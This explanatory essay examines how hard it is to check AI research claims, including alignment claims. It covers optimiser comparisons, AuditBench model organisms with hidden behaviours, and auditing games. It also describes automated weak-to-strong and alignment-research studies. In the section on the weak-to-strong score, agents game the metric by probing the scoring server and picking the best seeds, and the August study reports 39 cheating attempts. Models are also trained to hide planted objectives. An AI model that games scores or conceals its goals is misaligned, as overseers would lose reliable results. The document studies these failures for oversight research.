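Here m_t is a running average of recent slopes (how the error changes with w), and v_t is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v_t keeps parameters with steep slopes from taking much larger steps than the rest. The learning rate η controls the overall step size, λ pulls the parameters towards zero, and ε prevents division by zero. Researchers have to choose η, λ and ε, along with how quickly old slopes fade from the two averages and several other settings.

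Papers have claimed that new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these optimisers against AdamW, tuning all eleven with the same care. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model. A comparison with the untuned recipe could therefore show a twofold speed-up for a new optimiser that was no better than tuned AdamW.

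"Faster than AdamW" contains the universal claim that no choice of settings makes AdamW as fast. Wen and colleagues varied eight AdamW settings. Trying every combination of five values for each would take 5^8 = 390,625 training runs. They instead varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the error, and repeated the process until no single change helped. This could still miss a better combination that requires changing two settings at once.

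Speed here means how little text an optimiser needs to reach a given level of error. If a new optimiser needs 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and AdamW needs 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3. After fair tuning, no optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank as the models grew.

| Parameters in the model | Speed-up of the best new optimisers over tuned AdamW |
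| --- | --- |
| 130 million | Up to 1.4 |
| 300 to 520 million | About 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 |

Even the 1.1-fold speed-up may overstate the time saved, because the best new optimisers, such as Muon and Soap, do more computing per step. Good programming can keep the extra computing below 10%, but an overhead close to that limit would use up nearly all of the speed-up. On ten standard tests, the 1.2-billion-parameter models trained longest averaged 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon, so Muon brought no visible gain in ability.

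Careful tuning doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The original test of the optimiser Sophia against AdamW used a properly tuned learning rate for AdamW but didn't fully shuffle the training text. This made AdamW work best at a much lower learning rate than it otherwise would. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models below half a billion parameters. To find such a fault, a checker has to examine code unrelated to the optimiser.

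Semenov and colleagues ran another large comparison at about the same time and found that Mars, a variant of AdamW, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found the reverse. They put most of the difference down to how much text each group's models processed per step, which depended on the groups' hardware. If so, both rankings could be correct under each group's conditions, and "Muon is faster than Mars" is too vague to check.

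The error curves of two optimisers may cross several times during training, so a checker who compares them halfway through can pick the wrong one. The checker therefore has to train with both optimisers to the end.

### Claims about models nobody has trained

AI companies mostly want to know what will work on models far larger than the ones in these experiments. Wen and colleagues trained no model larger than 1.2 billion parameters. By extending the trend to 7 billion, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at that size. They needed only a curve fitted to runs they had already completed, but testing the prediction would require new runs at the larger size.

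The compute needed for a training run grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text. Under the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times the parameters needs about 100 times the compute. One run at 7 billion parameters therefore takes about as much compute as 34 runs at 1.2 billion, and one at 70 billion takes about as much as 3,400. A fair comparison needs at least two runs at the large size, and more if the settings have to be tuned again.

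A company that is going to train a large model anyway can try a new optimiser at little extra cost. Kimi K2, a large language model, was trained with a variant of the Muon optimiser, which shows that the variant works at that size. But finding out whether AdamW would have been slower requires a second training run, and a company has little reason to pay for a model it doesn't need.

Researchers can narrow the uncertainty by testing intermediate sizes. Wen and colleagues used smaller models to predict the best AdamW settings for 1.2 billion parameters, then ran a full search at that size and found that the predicted settings came very close to the best ones. That supports their method of choosing settings up to 1.2 billion parameters, but the estimate for 7 billion still assumes that the trend continues. The potential savings can justify some expensive tests. The main training phase accounted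 for over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a large model, and a true speed-up of 1.1 times would reduce the text processed in that phase by about 9%.

### Rerunning a whole paper

A checker can begin by seeing whether a paper's code produces the published numbers. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published studies when given the code and data. Kirgis and colleagues say that AI models have become far better at such work in two years, so agents could take over much of it.

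Agents need something to rerun, though. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate at least part of the research process. Code was public for 83% of them, but only 38% had public random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or logs needed to repeat a particular run. Without these, a checker who gets 71% where the paper reports 73% may not be able to tell whether the difference comes from chance, a mistake, or selective reporting of the highest of many results.

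Only 38% of the systems had any reported method for checking that their findings were new. Ding and colleagues treat this figure as rough, because two people reading the same papers agreed less often about novelty checks than about which files were public.

Repeating a run exactly still doesn't show that the conclusion is right. If an optimiser paper used a badly tuned baseline, rerunning its code will reproduce the same unfair comparison. Ding and colleagues looked for systems that feed their own results into the next round of research and have some outside check on those results. Nine systems fed their results back in this way. Seven of them only repeated runs mechanically, an eighth relied on its developers' claim that it worked, and the ninth had outside validation but predates agents built on language models.

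### Six days of work and two rejections

Some research questions have no score for a program to measure. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and time on GPUs, the chips used for training AI models. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission.

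The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty machines. People had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. This surprised the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand, nine of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Yet both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resemble the data it was trained on. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, mostly on artificial changes to the data, and none helped. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model can detect such changes. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the agent's code would only have confirmed that the signals it tried had failed.

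The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. One pointed out that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish the general conclusion. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Their built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were better at checking research than at producing it. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. One of the outside AI tools recommended accepting early drafts.

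Each agent spent under $1,500 on model use, less than half its budget for that, plus the cost of the GPUs. Proper reviews took days of work by people who had spent months on the same question, so the study covered only two papers. Reviewing took far less time than the months of research behind the original papers, but probably more human time than the agents' work did. If few of the agents' papers are sound, delegating research to agents may save people little time.

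Blind review at a conference would take less time per paper, but a developer could submit many machine-written papers and announce only those accepted. Kirgis and colleagues avoid this by reporting every run, but their reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To test whether the choice of model explained the result, Kirgis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the question about changing data. It found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes and spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

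Two papers are too little evidence to establish how well agents do open-ended research in general, and newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading AI companies depends on such research. If most of that progress comes from improving results on fixed measures, such as training speed, automated checks could cover a large share of the work. If it depends on choosing the right question or knowing when to abandon an approach, expert review could limit the pace of research.

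The costs of producing and checking each kind of claim compare roughly as follows.

| Claim | Cost to produce | Cost to check | Main way the check fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A method multiplies matrices correctly | An automated search of unpublished size | Under a second of computing | The method is correct but isn't new or useful |
| The matrix exponent is below a stated bound | A search over millions of parameters | One test of the constraints, plus study of the theorem behind them | The theorem or the checking program contains an error |
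| A small model trains in record time | Up to thousands of short training runs | Dozens of reruns | A lucky run passes for a faster method |
| New code runs faster | An automated search with many timed trials | A short test, plus a careful reading of the test code | The code exploits a flaw in the test |
| A new optimiser beats the old one on small models | Runs of both methods, often with little tuning of the old one | Full tuning of both methods at several sizes | The old method is badly tuned |
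| The advantage holds for very large models | A curve fitted to smaller runs | At least two full-size training runs | The trend changes beyond the sizes tested |
| A paper's numbers are reproducible | The original experiments | One rerun, if the code, data and seeds are public | The rerun repeats a flawed experiment |
| A paper answers an open-ended question | Months for people; six days and under $1,500 plus GPUs for an agent's failed attempt | Days of an expert's time | The reviewer lacks the time or expertise to see that the conclusion doesn't follow |

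## Which alignment claims are cheap to check?

Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. Alignment researchers want to know how a model will behave when it could do serious harm, but they can't safely put it in that position, so they study substitutes such as test questions, weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. A claim about the substitute can be easy to check even when nobody knows how to check the corresponding claim about the real situation.

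Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether an agreed measure has improved. In what he calls normal science, they can test a claim by experiment or check its mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think about the claim and argue. This sorting doesn't depend on how much original thought went into the work. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it wasn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could check its equations and test its predictions.

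Alignment research includes all of these. Reducing how often a model flatters its users is "number go up" research. Finding that models trained on insecure code become misaligned in other ways is normal science. The first proposals for debate were conceptual and became testable only as AI systems improved. Carlsmith is hopeful about experimental work because researchers can alter a model at will and rerun it at computer speed, while biologists have to wait for slower physical processes. He is less hopeful about conceptual work because philosophers and futurists have a much weaker record of settling disagreements.

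A single paper may need every kind of evaluation. It might report that a model lied in 12% of test conversations, attribute the lies to something in the model's training, and predict that more capable models will lie too. Anyone with the model can check the 12%. Checking the explanation takes new experiments, and for now people can only argue about the prediction.

### Showing that a failure can happen

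Existence claims are the easiest to check. Researchers often support them with a model organism, a model they deliberately train to have a flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of these from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

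The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama, each to show a particular behaviour. They trained half on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which displayed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of the models then described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to. To confirm that the behaviours were present, they ran each model through 50 scenarios and had another AI model score the replies from 0 to 10. All 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. Since the models are public, a checker can repeat this test without training anything.

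Such a rerun shows whether a model can have the flaw and whether this kind of training can produce it, but not whether ordinary training would. The researchers know what caused the behaviour because they trained it in deliberately, but doing so also makes the model less realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model, so their models may be easier to investigate than one whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

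When a transcript shows a commercial model lying, the model is real, but the cause of the lie is unclear. The model may have misread the question, the prompt may have suggested a role, or training may have rewarded pleasing answers. To tell these apart, a checker has to vary one thing at a time. Even reproducing the lie may take many attempts, because a model's replies are partly random. If the lie appears in one reply out of 200, a checker who repeats the prompt 20 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it.

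A model's confession to misalignment isn't reliable evidence of that misalignment either. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their models' internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, which sent investigators after false leads.

### A score for weak supervision

Nobody knows how people should supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of the problem in which a weak model teaches a strong one. The weak model labels training examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model learns from these labels. Let w be the weak model's accuracy on a test, c the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s its accuracy after training by some new method without correct labels. The performance gap recovered is

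PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if all its labels had been correct. If the teacher scores 60% (w) and a student trained on correct labels scores 80% (c), a method that gets the student to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that gets it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to AI agents. The test was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

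Repeating a winning method takes much less work than finding it. One training run took under two hours, and even a method that trains 16 copies of the model might need only a day or so of computing. The researchers say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to propose them, though they don't give a figure. For a task with a numerical score, this directly supports Leike's view that evaluation is easier.

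But the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR, so an agent could work out the correct answer to a test question by changing its prediction and seeing whether the score went up or down. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked.

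None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on a separate set of harder questions, a common defence against overfitting, didn't expose all the tricks. In mathematics and coding, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder questions, presumably because those contained the same patterns. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating, and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods.

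The researchers then tested two of the agents' ideas on other kinds of data. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned method scored about half as much. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, where it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical account describes one with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. The trial tested only one idea and used a simple way of extracting the model's judgements, so it is weak evidence that the ideas fail on large models, but it shows that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a gain on a commercial one.

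Computing the PGR also requires correct answers to the test questions, which the researchers had and hid from the agents. The experiment is meant to represent people supervising a model that knows more than they do. Those people won't have correct answers to the hardest questions, so they can't compute the PGR.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) applied the same approach to ten familiar problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small model, and each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU.

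The researchers measured each problem with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method closed. They combined these fractions with the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets 0, while the ordinary average would give it 60%. This makes it hard to get a high overall score by exploiting one badly designed benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

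The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a final test, they beat the untrained model in almost every comparison using Petri, a program that holds adversarial conversations with a model and scores its behaviour. In a side experiment where agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to other tests.

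These checks are stronger than those in the April study. Once the benchmarks exist, testing a method takes only half an hour of training plus the time to run the tests. Most of the human effort goes into choosing benchmarks that measure the right thing. The paper says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, but people chose the benchmarks, and an AI model grades the answers on some of them. Another version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" instead.

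The comparison with people is harder to interpret. The researchers recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, gave each up to eight hours to develop an idea, and tested the resulting 30 ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method won on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could learn from each result and try again, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. According to Anthropic's summary, on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, and the human ideas closed 20%. Yet the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. The researchers say this isn't a direct comparison.

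They also used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and found it in 39. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the confirmed cheats became a reported method. The agents often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, which made them easier to catch, but Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

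In the most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. It used only about 2,400 training examples. But Petri scores guided this search, whereas Petri had been an independent test in the main experiment, so the 65% could partly reflect adaptation to Petri. Neither figure covers failures outside the ten.

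### Audits with a planted answer

An audit of a model for hidden flaws is hard to grade because nobody knows what the auditor should have found. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw and other teams look for it, so the organisers can grade each team by comparing its answer with the planted flaw.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams looking for the objective discovered it. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. An outside auditor who can only chat with a commercial model is more like the team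 that failed.

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so later researchers used AI investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that tended to fixate on its early ideas when it played the same game. Running many copies and combining their findings made the investigator about three times as successful. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 times on each of their 56 models with each set of tools.

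| Auditor | What it audited | Access | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four human teams | One model with a hidden objective | Training data for the teams that succeeded | 3 of 4 teams |
| AI investigator | The same model | Chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | 13% of single runs; 42% with many runs combined |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 models with planted behaviours | Chat only | 35.5% |
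| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The same 56 models | Chat, plus an AI helper that got the model to continue varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The 14 hardest of these models | Average over all sets of tools | 22.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The organisers could score runs this way because they knew the answer. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses, most or all of them wrong. These success rates are therefore not directly comparable with the rate at which an auditor could confidently identify a flaw in an ordinary model. A stronger investigator than Haiku might also do better.

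The games illustrate that a suspicion is much easier to check than to think of. When the investigator could only chat with the models, it rarely discovered the ones that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. A tool that made a model write the user's side of a conversation produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. Once somebody suspects this bias, they need only a few matched prompts to check for it.

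A tool's findings can also mislead an investigator. When Haiku could read summaries of Petri's conversations, it succeeded in 30.9% of runs, slightly fewer than with chat alone. It got better at noticing models that deferred to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at noticing models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and Haiku spent much of its time following them up. The August study used Petri to look for specified failures, so these results don't undermine its findings on those failures. But they suggest that a good result from the standard scenarios is little evidence that a model lacks problems the scenarios weren't written to reveal.

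### An explanation that random numbers could match

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. If x is the list of numbers that describes the activity at one point in a text, the autoencoder approximates it as

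x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k,

where each d is the direction that represents one feature, each f is the feature's strength, and most of the strengths are zero. Researchers look at the passages where a feature is strong and try to name what they have in common, such as legal language or computer code. If people or AI models can use the name to predict where else the feature will be strong, it counts as interpretable.

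Many features pass this test. This supports the idea that autoencoders discover the concepts a model uses, but only if a method that can't have discovered those concepts would score lower. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied autoencoders to language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The features could still get interpretability scores surprisingly close to those from a trained model. One possible reason is that the text itself has a structure that a random network preserves, in which case the features would describe the text and not anything the model had learned.

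Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a different control. They kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, either the directions of its features or the pattern of when they were active. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting a property of the text from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at altering the model's output through changes to features. In a test with artificial data, where the true features were known, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

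Autoencoders can still be useful. In one set of runs in AuditBench, they raised an investigator's success rate at spotting a model's bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16, by drawing its attention to governance-related features. The investigator could test that lead by talking to the model, so the lead didn't have to correctly explain how the model worked. Across all the models, though, autoencoders gave little benefit.

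Repeating the original experiment would have found nothing wrong, because the scores were real. Somebody had to think of a comparison that could disprove the explanation. Running that comparison takes about the same kind of work as the original experiment, so checking the claim may not take much less computing than producing it.

### Is the model safe overall?

Developers eventually have to combine all such results to decide whether to release a model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call the result an overall safety assessment. It estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A good assessment has to show that the risk is low and also be calibrated, so that about 99% of the models assessed as 99% likely to be safe are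 safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-run alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments even if none of the AI systems doing the research are scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues start with tasks that have no clear criteria for success. Some of these are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define exactly what a bus looks like. In other tasks, people's judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think an overall assessment depends on at least two of these.

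Rerunning an experiment can't settle how much a substitute measurement reveals about the real model. A reviewer may agree that an experiment on a model organism was sound and still have to decide how relevant it is to a new, more capable model. The result on Claude Sonnet 4 is a mild example, since the method's success on small models had seemed relevant to a commercial one.

The other task is combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies look for signs of it. Each would find nothing if the model were safe, and would miss a scheming model half the time. If the misses are independent, ten clean results reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models work. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which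 case they would find nothing even if the model were scheming. Ten clean results then reduce the chance of scheming only to about 1 in 41, which is a hundred times higher. Ninety more clean results from studies based on the same assumption would hardly change it.

A reviewer could check each of the ten papers and correctly find nothing wrong. The mistake would be to treat them as independent, and a reviewer who shared the papers' common assumption could easily miss it. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI researchers, because copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. They add that debate and similar methods don't yet solve it. Those methods divide a claim into parts and assume that people can easily combine the answers, but this is hard when the answers are probabilities that depend on one another.

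Bowkis and colleagues share the worry that training on human approval favours mistakes that reviewers can't see. Reviewers' past success at catching mistakes then becomes a poor guide to their future success. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it and infer that it is being tested.

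In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a mistaken assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith similarly argues that a developer can retry a failed training run for a more capable model, but may not get a second chance if a safety argument has a critical flaw.

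Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the difficulty is manageable. He accepts that a safety argument is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement. But he doubts that developers need major conceptual advances to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best people. He would first automate experimental work, which people can evaluate fairly well, and use it to improve how they evaluate the rest. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI model, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them.

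AuditBench already does something like this for audits. Because the researchers knew what was wrong with each model, they could tell that some promising tools made investigators less successful. Anthropic's automated researchers could run many more such experiments, and the company hopes that better weak-supervision methods will eventually help train AI systems to judge work that has no numerical score. But it also expects evaluation to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck.

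Bowkis and colleagues recommend mostly the same experiments as Carlsmith. They suggest giving non-experts problems that experts can already judge, and having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them. They are less confident than Carlsmith about what success would prove. To know whether a method that works on problems with known answers also works on harder problems without them, developers need either a theory that predicts when it will or a way to check the harder answers. Their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often overall assessments go wrong. Carlsmith's optimism relies on the record of other sciences, where researchers had more chances to recover from mistakes.

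## What does it cost to check a claim about all of a model's behaviour?

Any overall safety assessment includes an estimate of how rarely a model will do something dangerous. If a developer has a transcript of a model helping somebody attack a power grid, a checker can confirm with one run, using the same prompt and random seed, that the model can do this. To confirm that the model does it in fewer than one in a million conversations, the checker needs about three million runs in which it never happens.

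### Three million clean runs

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each independent trial. It then gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. A checker who wants 95% confidence needs enough trials that a model with failure rate p would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the checker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For a rate of one in a million, the exact number of trials needed is 2,995,731. If one failure turns up, the checker needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

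*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. A failure rate of one in a million means an average of 1,000 failures per billion uses. To show that a model averages at most one failure per billion uses, a checker would need three billion trials without a failure.

Good models can fail this test too. A model that fails on average once in three million trials is three times as safe as the claim requires, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. A model would need a failure rate of about one in 30 million to pass 90% of the time. And if a developer tests 20 versions of a model that all have a failure rate of exactly one in a million, on average one of them will pass.

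Somebody also has to judge the replies. At one minute each, three million replies would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An AI judge is much faster, but if it misses half the failures, the checker needs twice as many trials, or six million. If it also wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, people will have to review about 6,000 false alarms.

Checking something can therefore take far more work than making it. In the August study of ten alignment failures, each attempt at a fix took about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. If that GPU can produce one reply per second, it would need 35 days to produce three million replies, roughly 1,700 times as long as the training. A developer who wants to know that the fix works this well needs the same three million trials, but a checker who doesn't trust the developer has to run them again, because the developer could have left out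 the failures.

### Flying for a million years

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a 10^-9 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

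Programmers usually fix each fault they find, but extrapolating the resulting improvement may not save much time. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because the last bugs hardly ever cause a failure.

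Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a period without failures. If the person had no view beforehand and saw t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Testers would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before the system had an even chance of a billion more.

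Strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a company's unbroken record of success with a development method, could make up for some of the missing tests. If somebody starts with no opinion about the method and sees it succeed n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models in a row would therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next one isn't safe, even if it closely resembled the others. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test without failures raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

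Language models have one advantage over flight software, which is that developers can run many copies at once and test them much faster than any one user would use them. Butler and Finelli calculate that, with the same kind of speed-up, 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that handled only one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. A large company could afford to test a model on three million short conversations. Three million trials of an agent that works for hours would be much less practical. At $5 each, they would cost $15 million, and if failures could damage other people's computers, the tests would also need a secure copy of the outside world.

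### Learning, testing and measuring distance

The rule of three applies to a single yes-or-no property, such as whether a reply is dangerous. Other claims, such as "the new version behaves like the old one", concern the whole distribution of a model's outputs. Researchers in distribution testing study how many samples it takes to check such claims.

Suppose every output falls into one of a million categories. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. With N outcomes and an error of ε, the number of samples grows as follows, ignoring constant factors.

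| Task | Samples needed | With N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn the distribution to within ε | N/ε² | 100 million |
| Decide whether it is exactly uniform or at least ε away | √N/ε² | 100,000 |
| Estimate its distance from uniform to within ε | N/(ε² ln N) | About 7 million |

Testing whether a distribution is uniform takes relatively few samples because the checker only has to count matches, which are pairs of samples with the same outcome. 100,000 samples form about five billion pairs. With a million equally likely outcomes, one pair in a million matches on average, giving about 5,000 matches. If the distribution is 0.1 away from uniform, the average is at least 5,200. Chance typically moves the count for a uniform distribution by about 70, so the checker can usually tell the two cases apart, even though over 90% of the possible outcomes have never appeared.

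Counting coincidences is much less useful for estimating how far a distribution is from uniform than for testing whether it is uniform. The count can double because half the outcomes never occur, which is a distance of 0.5 from uniform, or because a single outcome occurs once in 1,000 samples and the rest are equally likely, which is a distance of only 0.001. More elaborate counts can distinguish these cases, but Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved in 2011 that no method can estimate distances in general with far fewer than N/ln N samples. In the example, testing for uniformity needs a thousandth of the samples needed to learn the distribution, but estimating the distance needs about a fourteenth.

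Checkers usually need to estimate how far a model is from its target, because a trained model hardly ever matches the target exactly and they want to accept one that comes close. Language models also have far more than a million possible outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that GPT-2 Small, an old model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can produce about 10^47 different ten-token texts. Even the square root of that is about 3 × 10^23. In practice, checkers have to sort outputs into a manageable number of categories, and they miss changes that stay within one category.

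### A prover who has seen more data

A prover who has already learned the distribution may be able to help the checker. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2018) showed that a written proof can reduce the number of samples needed to about the square root of the usual number, but no further. For some properties, questioning the prover can reduce the number exponentially more, as long as the checker keeps its random choices secret.

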